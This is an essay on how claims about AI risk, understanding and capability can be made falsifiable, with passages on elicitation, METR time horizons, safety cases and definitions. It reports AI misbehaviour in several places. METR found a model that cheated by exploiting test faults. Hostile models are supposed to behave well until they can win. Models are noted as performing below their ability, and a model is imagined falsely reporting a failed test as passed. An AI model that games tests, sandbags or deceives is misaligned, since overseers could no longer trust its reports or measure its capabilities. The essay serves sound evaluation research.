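Barnett and colleagues call the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares unfalsifiable, but they also offer evidence against it. They write that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although this is what the theory would most naturally predict. If that prediction failed, the theory can be tested. Their point may be that the theory, as most people would understand it, made a prediction that failed, and that its defenders now read it in a way that makes no prediction. That complaint would be fair if they could show that the reading changed, but they admit that they don't know whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their past claims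 or always made claims vague enough to fit anything. Their observation dates from November 2025, and people would have to check it again for each new generation of models.

S.K. explains the lack of plots differently. No existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. This may well be true, but if hostile models behave as well as friendly ones until they can win, good behaviour before then is not evidence for either theory. The lack of plots then doesn't refute the alarm, but only because the alarm no longer predicts whether such models will plot.

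Some people who share the alarm reply that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival, so the problem applies equally to both sides. If two theories predict the same observations until somebody builds a superintelligence, no earlier observation can favour either one, and the optimists' theory is as untestable as the pessimists'. Suppose one engineer says a new dam will burst when the reservoir is full and another says it will hold. If neither expects anything unusual while the reservoir is half full, the second can't fault the first for failing to predict cracks.

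This is a good reply to anyone who treats "unfalsifiable" as a reason to believe the opposite, but it relies on an unusual sense of the word. Popper applied falsifiability to individual claims, and a claim can be falsifiable when its opposite is not. A single burst would refute "This dam will never burst", but no number of years without one would refute "This dam will burst one day". The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares is falsifiable by this standard, because a superintelligence trained by today's methods that left people alive would contradict it. But that test requires building a superintelligence, so it can't help anyone decide whether to build one, and Barnett and colleagues are right to want a test that can be run sooner.

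Their demand for early predictions is also more reasonable when a theory's supporters are more confident. If the first engineer's understanding of the concrete makes her nearly certain that the dam will burst, she should be able to say something about how the concrete behaves now. She could answer that people sometimes know how a process will end without knowing its steps, as when they predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess but can't predict a single move. But that confidence comes from thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players, and there is no comparable record of contests between people and a superintelligence.

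### Machines without motives

John Searle argued in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his October 2014 review of Bostrom's book in The New York Review of Books, that people need not fear that computers without consciousness will turn on them and kill them "all by themselves". He granted that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody cares whether a computer that flies aeroplanes is conscious. But if people are worried about a maliciously motivated superintelligence, he argued, the malice has to be real, which requires consciousness. He wrote that computers that are not conscious have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

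Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, answers that Searle has this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in what it does, whether or not it is conscious. Computers that drive cars can already hurt people, and a computer that ran the whole world economy could do far more damage without any malice. As evidence that Searle thinks otherwise, Hibbard quotes his remark that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". This is slightly unfair, because Searle was writing about the project of building an artificial brain, where he had good reason to care more about the processes than the behaviour. The rest of Hibbard's reply doesn't depend on the quotation.

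Searle also misdescribed Bostrom's worry. MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, explained in its response, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), that Bostrom's scenario involves a machine that becomes very good at planning and science, not one that learns to hate people. The machine treats people as resources or competition because this helps with whatever it is doing. Bostrom had written that he took no position on whether a superintelligence would have "true intentionality", a question he thought irrelevant to his concerns.

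MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains how good decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen goal can cause harm. If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose the hospital scores its prescription checker only on how few dangerous combinations get past it. The checker would get a perfect score by rejecting every prescription, and patients would go without their medicines even if the checker was not designed to harm them.

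Searle's conclusion sounds like a prediction about what computers will do, but it is safer to read it as two different claims:

- No unconscious computer will kill people out of real malice.
- No unconscious computer will kill people.

If real malice requires consciousness, the first claim would be true even if unconscious machines killed everyone. The second claim could be false, and Searle gives no argument for it. On his account, a machine without a mind could behave exactly like one with a mind, so it could presumably behave exactly like a murderer. Searle complained in 1980 that his opponents trivialised a claim by redefining it, but here he does much the same to his reassurance by defining "motivation" so strictly.

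Searle also wrote that people design computers "to behave as if they had certain sorts of psychology". He may have meant that computers do only what their designers intend, so any danger comes from people. This reading is more useful because it would make his claim a testable one about behaviour, and a single harmful action that no designer intended would count against it. But his argument would then no longer depend on consciousness.

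Ned O'Gorman, who sympathised with much of Searle's philosophy, was not reassured either. He pointed out in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that people already behave as though computers believe and desire things, and he considered this a greater danger than truly intelligent machines. People who trust a computer's judgement can be harmed whether or not the computer has any judgement.

### What a denial of understanding predicts

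Other sceptics have said more about what machines without understanding would fail to do. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two islanders exchanging messages in English. Once it can predict their replies well, it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is chased by a bear and asks what to do with some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

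The octopus resembles the man in Searle's room, but Searle stipulated that the room's answers were perfect, while Bender and Koller expected their octopus to be found out. They tried similar questions on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. GPT-2 gave poor replies to a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear, and it couldn't complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that the sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only from text.

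This was a real prediction, and it failed the same year. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored 100% at adding two-digit numbers after seeing some worked examples. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only on text, so it counts as a pure language model. Today's chatbots easily answer both of Bender and Koller's questions, but their success is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text alone, because companies also train them on people's ratings and often on images.

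These results don't refute the main argument about meaning, which Bender and Koller presented as a point of principle. Its defenders can say that GPT-3 learned patterns among number words without connecting them to quantities, and that a model can give good advice about bears by recombining what people have written about them. That may be right. But once they accept that the octopus could pass these tests without understanding, the octopus becomes much more like Searle's room, and they can no longer treat failing the tests as the sign that it doesn't understand.

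In their first exchange, in 2022, Pinker and Aaronson discussed whether larger models would stop making the silly mistakes that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had been collecting from GPT-3. Pinker's answer was "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought that huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. He added that even if larger models did avoid the mistakes, this would not show that people use language the way GPT does, or that the models were approaching general intelligence.

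His doubt was a hedged prediction. The addition means he would not have changed his mind on either of the larger questions if the prediction had failed. This is reasonable on the question about people, because he had other evidence: GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, while children speak fairly well after three years. He had much less evidence on the question about general intelligence, since he thought the term meaningless. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, and he said this was because it could not represent intentions. Within a few years people were using its successors for all three, so either the successors can represent intentions or these tasks don't require it.

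Anyone who denies that a machine understands therefore has two options. They can name something the machine will fail to do because it doesn't understand, and risk being wrong, as Bender and Koller were about the sum. Or they can say that the machine might do everything an understanding machine would do and still not understand. Nobody can then refute them by pointing to its performance, but they have also said nothing about whether it could break into a network or design a poison. Their denial may still matter to the science of the mind, or to whether anyone owes the machine moral consideration.

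Someone who says that the machine will fail only in unfamiliar situations is still choosing the first option, and has to specify which situations count as unfamiliar before anyone sees the results. There is a good precedent for this claim in Vafa and colleagues' network, which predicted orbits well but forces badly.

Saying that a model lacks an ability isn't always reassuring, even when the claim predicts failures. If a model can't plan, people have less reason to fear that it will outwit them, but more reason to worry about relying on its plans. Suppose someone warns a hospital that its prescription checker doesn't really understand pharmacology. The hospital should ask which prescriptions the checker will get wrong. If the answer is those with three or more drugs, the hospital can test the checker on some of them and have a pharmacist check the rest. If the person expects no particular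 errors, the hospital has learned nothing about the risk to its patients.

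## What a success or a failure shows about capability

Predicting that a machine will fail at a task means claiming that it cannot do the task, which requires a different kind of test from a claim that it can. Suppose a security firm wants to know whether a model can break into a type of web server. If the model breaks in, and does so again in a repeat test, the firm knows that it can. If the model fails, the firm knows only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that much time. Someone else might get it to succeed by giving it a better tool, showing it two solved examples or training it a little further.

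One success shows that a system can do a task, but failures do not show that it cannot while better elicitation remains possible. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, training and effort that people use to draw out a system's best performance. A claim that a system cannot do a task covers every method, including those nobody has thought of yet, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the effort behind the failed attempts.

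Developers nevertheless need "cannot" claims, because they often have to show that a model is safe to release. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study the documents that set out such arguments. Their example of a claim is that a model "cannot perform X harmful capability". They point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after training it. Further training or new tools can then change what the model can do. A hospital that buys a model from a supplier may not even know when the supplier has updated it.

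Many failures have mundane causes, such as an ambiguous question, an answer that varies from one run to the next, or marking software that misreads a correct answer. For these reasons, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, and looks for a stable pattern across many similar items.

A single success can mislead too. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any text, including a proof of a famous theorem, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. So a success establishes a capability only if people can repeat it. How often the model must succeed depends on the task, since a model that writes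 a working computer virus one time in fifty is already a problem.

### Putting a limit on the effort

Both kinds of claim can be made refutable by stating how much effort they cover. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) fixes a computing budget for reasoning problems and classifies each problem by how likely a model is to solve it within that budget. If the probability is above one bound, the model solves the problem reliably. If it is below a second, much lower bound, success is practically impossible. Between the two bounds, neither "can" nor "cannot" is a good description.

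The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A model in the bottom row looks harmless after an examiner's hundred attempts, but not after an attacker's ten thousand. Repetition helps the attacker only if he can recognise a success. A break-in is obvious when it happens, but someone with no laboratory training who has ten thousand recipes for a poison can't pick out the one that works.

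The security firm could therefore replace its question with two claims about the same trial:

- *Can:* three experts with two weeks, $10,000 of computing and ordinary internet access will get this model to break into the test server.
- *Cannot:* three experts with those resources will not.

The second claim is false if the experts succeed, and the first is false if they run out of time or money. One team might be lucky or unlucky, so a more careful claim would be that at least half of such teams succeed, and the firm would need several teams to test it. How reassuring a failure is also depends on the budget. A failure after two weeks is a reason to worry less about attackers with two weeks, but a poor guide to what a government agency could do in a year.

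METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the amount of money at which an AI agent and human labour buy the same improvement. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made very fast, and let each run cost up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while METR estimates that people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1%. The resulting horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

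Testing could have disproved the claim "GPT-5 cannot improve this record for $10,000", but it did not. The claim does not cover a budget of $100,000 or a record with more room for improvement.

### What it is for a model to try

A budget limits the search for a method, but the examiners still have to decide which outputs count as successes or failures at the task. For example, a model's refusal to write a virus doesn't show that it lacks the ability to write a good one. Harding and Sharadin deal with this problem by asking what a model would do if it tried.

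They start from the account they think most AI researchers use, in which a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. A man called Kevin might sort genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has memorised those particular vases, or because he sorts them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, a model told to answer 57 to every question will be right about 23 + 34.

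Their alternative is a conditional analysis. Roughly, a model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as a short name for the part about explanation, and they don't claim that the model has a will or an intention. They suggest testing for it by changing the input:

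- Changes that matter to the task should change the output.
- Changes that don't matter should leave the output as it was.

If a model is trying to add when asked "What is 23 + 34?", its answer will change if 23 becomes 24 and stay the same if the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to say 57 fails the first check, and a model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second. A model that always forgets to carry will wrongly say that 28 + 34 is 52, but it is still trying to add, because its answers depend on the numbers.

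Harding and Sharadin turn this into a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and write many questions that call for it.
2. Put the questions to the model under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Test each output for trying, using a test chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail.
4. Conclude that the model can do X if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

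Counting refusals as failures can change a result completely. Suppose examiners ask a model for 100 harmful programs, and it refuses 95 times and writes five that all work. It succeeded on 5% of the requests but 100% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse mostly reduces how often it tries, not how well it does when it tries, because a clever prompt or a little further training often brings the behaviour back. Five attempts are still weak evidence, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a task that a model tries only in a narrow range of cases. A system may also perform below its ability, so a low score is weaker evidence about what it can do than a high one.

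The account faces an old objection to analyses of this kind. A nervous dancer may dance well when she isn't thinking about it and flail whenever she tries to. A similar problem arises if training works so perfectly that no prompt would ever get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could also require that there be something the model has a real chance of doing that would lead to success. For a safety claim, the answer again depends on the budget. If the budget includes further training, the examiners should check whether a small amount of it makes the model attempt the task.

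They also accept that their test for trying is limited because it is based only on behaviour. It can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in every situation, and for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters. In those cases they would look inside the model, much as Beckmann and Queloz propose for understanding.

People can also too easily excuse a failure by saying the model wasn't trying, or dismiss a success as a coincidence, just as they can blame the test. Requiring examiners to decide in advance how they will test whether the model is trying largely prevents this. The procedure's last step is weaker. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a model is *not* able to do X if no set of conditions works, but examiners can try only a few sets, so they can properly conclude only that the model fails under the conditions they tried.

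### One set of runs and three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time that a skilled person needs for the task, not the time for which the model works. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It finds how often a model succeeds at each one, fits a curve to the results and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A simple curve of this type is

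*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person takes, *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of success, *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and *b* equal to 1, the model would complete 89% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

To place the crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated the crossing point at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

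In June 2026, a different problem arose with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate then depended on what METR did with the runs in which this happened:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
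|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

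An invented example shows how a marking rule can move a horizon by so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, fails three and passes four by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the examiners drop those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. With *b* equal to 1, curves that fit these rates have horizons of about 7, 16 and 37 hours. The gap is wider if success falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

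The model did the same things under all three rules. Only METR's rule about how a model may arrive at its answer changed. An output-only definition cannot include such a rule, because a submission that passes the final check passes however the model produced it. The steps along the way are also outputs, and examiners can read them in the transcript, but examiners who mark the transcript are no longer judging the model by its answers alone. They may also learn more. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that when tests have become too easy to separate models by their scores, the transcripts still contain evidence about capability. In some subjects, that evidence is in the models' reasoning and use of tools.

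How to score cheating depends on the claim being tested. An employer who wants software that follows the specification should count cheating as failure, because the work wasn't done. Someone worried about break-ins may care more about the cheating, because in each case the system found a way around a restriction, and one repeatable success is enough to show that it can. But the 270-hour figure doesn't measure that ability either, because METR chose and timed its tasks as programming problems.

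Dropping the runs in which the model cheated is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, if a model that cheats is not trying to do the task. It measures how long a task the model can complete without cheating. But the remaining runs may be a biased sample. If the model cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it, dropping those runs removes failures and makes the estimated time horizon too long. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

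METR still reached a conclusion about safety. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible, or that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable evidence, but a trend is least useful for identifying a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

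### Longer tasks and tasks without an answer key

A time horizon also depends on which tasks the examiners choose. METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, and none involved working with other agents. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are too unrealistic for the graph to show whether AI could replace office workers. METR itself had listed these differences from real work.

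In November 2026, METR published results from new tests, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

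The models did worse where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result supports the claim that the models didn't design a useful test with METR's instructions and budget. It doesn't establish that they can't design one, and a single useful design would refute that broader claim.

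OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If success falls steadily with task length, the length at which the agents succeed half the time is at most about four hours, which is less than a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that METR's graph greatly overstates what AI can do in real work.

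A time horizon measured on tidy tasks should not be treated as a horizon for all tasks. OpenAI's success rates vary just as much by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. An examiner testing a capability also looks for conditions in which the model does well, whereas records of real work include vague requests and missing information. A low success rate at work is therefore good evidence about what a company will get from its agents this month, but weaker evidence about what they could do for someone who set up the tasks more carefully.

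### Which system gets the credit

Saying that "the model" can do something leaves open what counts as the model. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which people make claims about AI systems:

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base system | A technique or design, before any training | Language models in general |
| Trained system | A particular model after training, with its parameters fixed | GPT-6 Astra |
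| Embedded system | A trained system with resources that it uses while running | Astra with a store of its earlier reasoning |
| Distributed system | Several systems, resources or people as one unit | Astra and a security expert working together |

The levels help to explain two very different scores that Astra received in September 2026 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark puts a model into a game it has never seen, with no instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve essentially all of the games. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on another.

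ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested two embedded systems built around the same trained system. The standard set-up removes a model's reasoning after every move, so that ARC Prize can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The other set-up used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context and let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", which credits the trained system and leaves out the memory. Harding and Sharadin's account partly supports OpenAI. They treat everything around the core model as part of the conditions, and they hold that a model has an ability if it succeeds under some set of conditions. They also argue that a fair comparison should give each model the conditions that suit it best, because identical conditions can hold back one model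 more than another. On that view, the 62.7% score shows how Astra performs under conditions that hold it back.

ARC Prize's policy also has a good reason. If each company designs its own set-up, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from better engineering around it. Giving every company the same budget for its set-up would help. Until then, 62.7% is the better figure for ranking Astra against models that took the standard test, and 99.9% is better for judging what Astra can do. Anyone making a "cannot" claim should use the higher figure. A developer who had tested only the standard set-up and announced that Astra could not solve a third of these games would have been wrong, because the same model scored 99.9% with a different set-up.

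A claim can also be true at one level, such as the public product, and false at another, such as the trained system. OpenAI restricts Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities to a small group of vetted users. If the restrictions work, the public product can't do what the trained system can. Harding and Sharadin say that a model behind a perfect filter keeps the general ability but lacks the ability as deployed. A safety claim about the product would then be correct, but it would not cover a thief who copied the model and ran it without the filter.

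The distributed level matters for claims about misuse. A model might be unable to write malicious software on its own, but a beginner could write it with the model's help by testing each draft and reporting the errors. Testing the model alone gives no direct evidence about what the pair can do. To test the claim that a model cannot help an untrained person make a nerve agent, examiners have to consider the person and the model together.

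### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers sometimes say that they cannot rule out that a model reaches some threshold of dangerous capability, instead of saying what it can or cannot do. This is a claim about their evidence rather than about the model. It means that what they know is compatible with the model reaching the threshold.

| Statement | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|
| The model reaches the threshold. | Failure in a test, with a stated budget, that any model at the threshold would pass |
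| The model does not reach the threshold. | One repeatable success at the threshold task |
| We cannot rule out that it reaches the threshold. | Evidence, already in the developer's hands, that excluded it |

If a developer says it can't rule out that a model is above a capability threshold, later discoveries about the model don't refute that statement. If the model turns out to be far below the threshold, the developer can say that nobody knew this at the time, and if it turns out to be above, the developer never denied it. A critic would have to show that the tests had already ruled this out. For example, the threshold might be a 5% chance of breaking into a server, and the developer might have seen no successes in 100 fair attempts. That puts the success rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, so the developer could have ruled out a rate above the threshold for attempts of that kind.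 With only 20 failed attempts, the rate could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level, and the statement would be correct.

A developer can truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" about a capability after testing very little, or not at all. The statement is informative only alongside an account of which tests the developer ran, how much effort it put in and how sure it wanted to be before ruling the capability out.

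According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigation of Anthropic reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If a company's threshold were a doubling of this rate, METR could not determine from this result whether Anthropic had reached it. METR could rule out, at that level of confidence, that the rate had tripled or stayed the same. Anyone with the data can check these conclusions, but the interval covers only the growth in scores, not whether the scores are a good measure of progress.

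Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The blogger thezvi quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her claim is about what has happened at Anthropic, so better data on the company's progress could show that it is wrong.

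OpenAI says that Astra crosses its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which Business Standard explains as the ability to find unknown flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely without help. OpenAI reports that during testing Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, a component of Google's browser. If the report is accurate, these successes show that Astra can do this at least sometimes. Failures on other software would not change that, but they could count against a claim that Astra does so reliably.

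A finding of "cannot rule out" is most useful when a company has agreed in advance what it will do in response. If its policy is to apply the strictest safeguards unless tests have ruled out that a model crosses the threshold, it must apply them while it is uncertain, which gives it a reason to test harder. If the policy requires safeguards only after somebody has shown that the model crosses the threshold, the company can release the model without them despite the same uncertainty, and harder tests can only cost it money.

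## How to state a definition so that the claim can fail

A company can agree in advance how it will respond to a finding only if everyone can tell whether the finding has occurred. Most safety claims are too vague for that, but people can usually rewrite them precisely enough. Rewriting a claim takes seven steps, each of which can go wrong in a recognisable way.

1. *Name the system and its tools.* Give the model's version, the software around it and any people who help it. Otherwise the supplier of a prescription checker can blame every failure on last month's version. The step has gone wrong if people credit successes to the model and blame failures on the set-up.
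2. *Rewrite the claim without the disputed word.* Two people can agree that a checker "understands" drugs and still expect different things of it on the ward. The step has gone wrong if the new phrase is as open to dispute as the old word.
3. *Keep the predicted outcome out of the definition.* If a "safe" model is one that harms nobody, then "safe models harm nobody" predicts nothing. To check, put the definition in place of the word. The step has gone wrong if the sentence now repeats itself.
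4. *Exclude trivial ways of succeeding.* A checker could pass by storing the answers, or by rejecting every prescription if examiners count only the dangers it misses. The step has gone wrong if somebody can describe a useless system that would pass.
5. *Fix the refuting observation, the number, the effort and the date.* Without a budget of effort, for example, no number of failures can establish that a model "cannot" do something. The step has gone wrong if two people accept the same results and disagree about whether the claim failed.
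6. *Reserve a test that the definition does not use.* One test only settles how people will use a word, and it takes a second to make the word predict anything. The step has gone wrong if the developer trained the model on the reserved test, or if that test is the first one with its questions reordered.
7. *Say beforehand which revisions would give up the claim.* If the checker fails on new drugs and the supplier then says it only ever meant common ones, the supplier has made a new claim. The step has gone wrong if every failure leads to a revision and nobody ever records a failure.

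### Doing without the word

The second step comes from *Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which took the idea from a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In its main example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When they stop using the word "sound", they turn out to agree about what happens in the forest. Albert meant that the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry meant that nobody hears it.

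Dropping a word can also reveal a disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that we would have artificial intelligence within thirty years. But he thought that asking them to describe what they expected to see, without words like "computers" or "think", might show that they expected quite different things.

He used the same method on the syllogism that all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, and so Socrates is mortal. If "human" means a mortal, featherless biped, the first premise becomes "all mortal, featherless bipeds are mortal", and nobody can know that Socrates fits the definition without already knowing that he is mortal. The third step is to check a definition for this fault.

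Yudkowsky's advice was to describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms", so a rewritten claim may mention a system's workings as well as its outputs. His follow-up, *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, warns against just finding a synonym. For example, the claim that a model deceived its supervisor could be rewritten as "The model recorded a failed test in its log and then told its supervisor that the test had passed." Someone who thinks deception requires more has to add what else they expect to see, such as that the model reports failures accurately when it gains nothing by hiding them.

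One reader of the original essay asked for an explanation of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for the kind of AI he hoped to build, without the word "friendly". The reply mentioned "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration", a phrase that is harder to check than the word it replaced. People can also drop the wrong word. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry doesn't. A reader pointed out that they might be thinking of different plants, because "hemlock" is also the name of a conifer.

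People could go on replacing words forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. Another reader suggested stopping once the two sides have designed an experiment that a third party could carry out without asking them further questions. This is a good rule for safety claims too, since the people who test a model often didn't make the claim about it.

### When a test gives no verdict

A claim also needs a rule for cases in which the test shows nothing either way. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, propose that examiners refuse to give a score when they lack the evidence for one, and report how often they refused. They tried this in a simulation of a system with 24 components under three levels of demand, giving 72 combinations. In 17 of these, the system used the component too rarely to tell whether it was working, and one more dropped out at a later check. The evidence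 would not have supported counting these 18 as healthy.

Before the final test, Zhu and Chang set a limit of 20% on how often fault-free components could look faulty. None of the 20 fault-free components they could assess looked faulty, and they concluded only that the rate was below 13.9% with 95% confidence. They work for a company and have tested the method only on their own simulator, so it is too early to say how well it would work elsewhere. But examiners of any system can adopt the rule of reporting "we did not detect a fault" and "we could not look" separately.

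### Two other procedures

Chen and colleagues give five steps for judging whether a system understands something:

1. Specify the system.
2. Specify what it is supposed to understand.
3. Say which notion of understanding is in use, and whether it requires a particular history or conscious experience.
4. Check that the evidence fits that notion and is broad enough for the claim, and narrow the claim if it isn't.
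5. State the conclusion.

The early steps overlap with the procedure above, and the third is better in one respect, because it makes people say whether they are talking about experience before they argue about test scores. The main difference is that the fourth step lets people narrow a claim to match the evidence. That is a good way to report results honestly. If a checker did well on common drugs and badly on new ones, the hospital should say so. But a claim that is narrowed to fit each result can never fail, so anyone testing a claim has to fix its scope before the test.

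A framework published in June 2026 scores definitions rather than claims. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, rates definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as low, partial or high on five questions:

- Could competent people agree on whether a given system meets the definition?
- Does it require breadth, across subjects that somebody fixed in advance?
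- Does it say whether the system has to set its own goals?
- Does it name a precise standard of comparison, such as which humans the system has to match?
- Does the same rule give comparable results over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who may change it.

Whether a claim about AGI is true can depend on a definition it leaves unstated. Aguilera Briones considers the claim that AGI has arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim can hold if AGI means doing better on a chosen set of tasks, but if it means matching the adult across the whole range of human mental abilities, the claim fails for the systems that researchers tested in 2025, which were very poor at storing long-term memories. The task-based definition scores low on four of the framework's five questions,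 largely because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the humans used for comparison. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same scores.

On the first question, Aguilera Briones writes that "a definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed", and adds that this is not a demand for falsifiability, because a definition is not a hypothesis. That is right, but it means that a high score on this question doesn't guarantee a testable claim. If understanding is defined as "scores at least 90% on the supplier's test", the definition is very definite, but the supplier's claim that models scoring 90% have understanding is true by definition. The framework can reject a vague definition, but people also have to check the sentence that uses the definition.

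### Three claims rewritten

All the numbers in the rewritten claims below are invented.

Start with "The model understands its instructions." A hospital might rewrite it like this:

> From March to May 2027, version 4.2 of our prescription checker, with its drug database but no internet access, will correctly carry out at least 95% of the written instructions that staff give it.

To test this, the hospital draws 1,000 of the instructions at random, and two pharmacists decide what each one required before they see what the checker did. The hospital rejects the claim if the checker gets more than 62 wrong. A checker that was right exactly 95% of the time would do that badly in about one test in 25. To catch stored responses, the hospital also changes a detail in some of the instructions, such as "under twelve" to "over twelve", and sees whether the checker's actions change to match.

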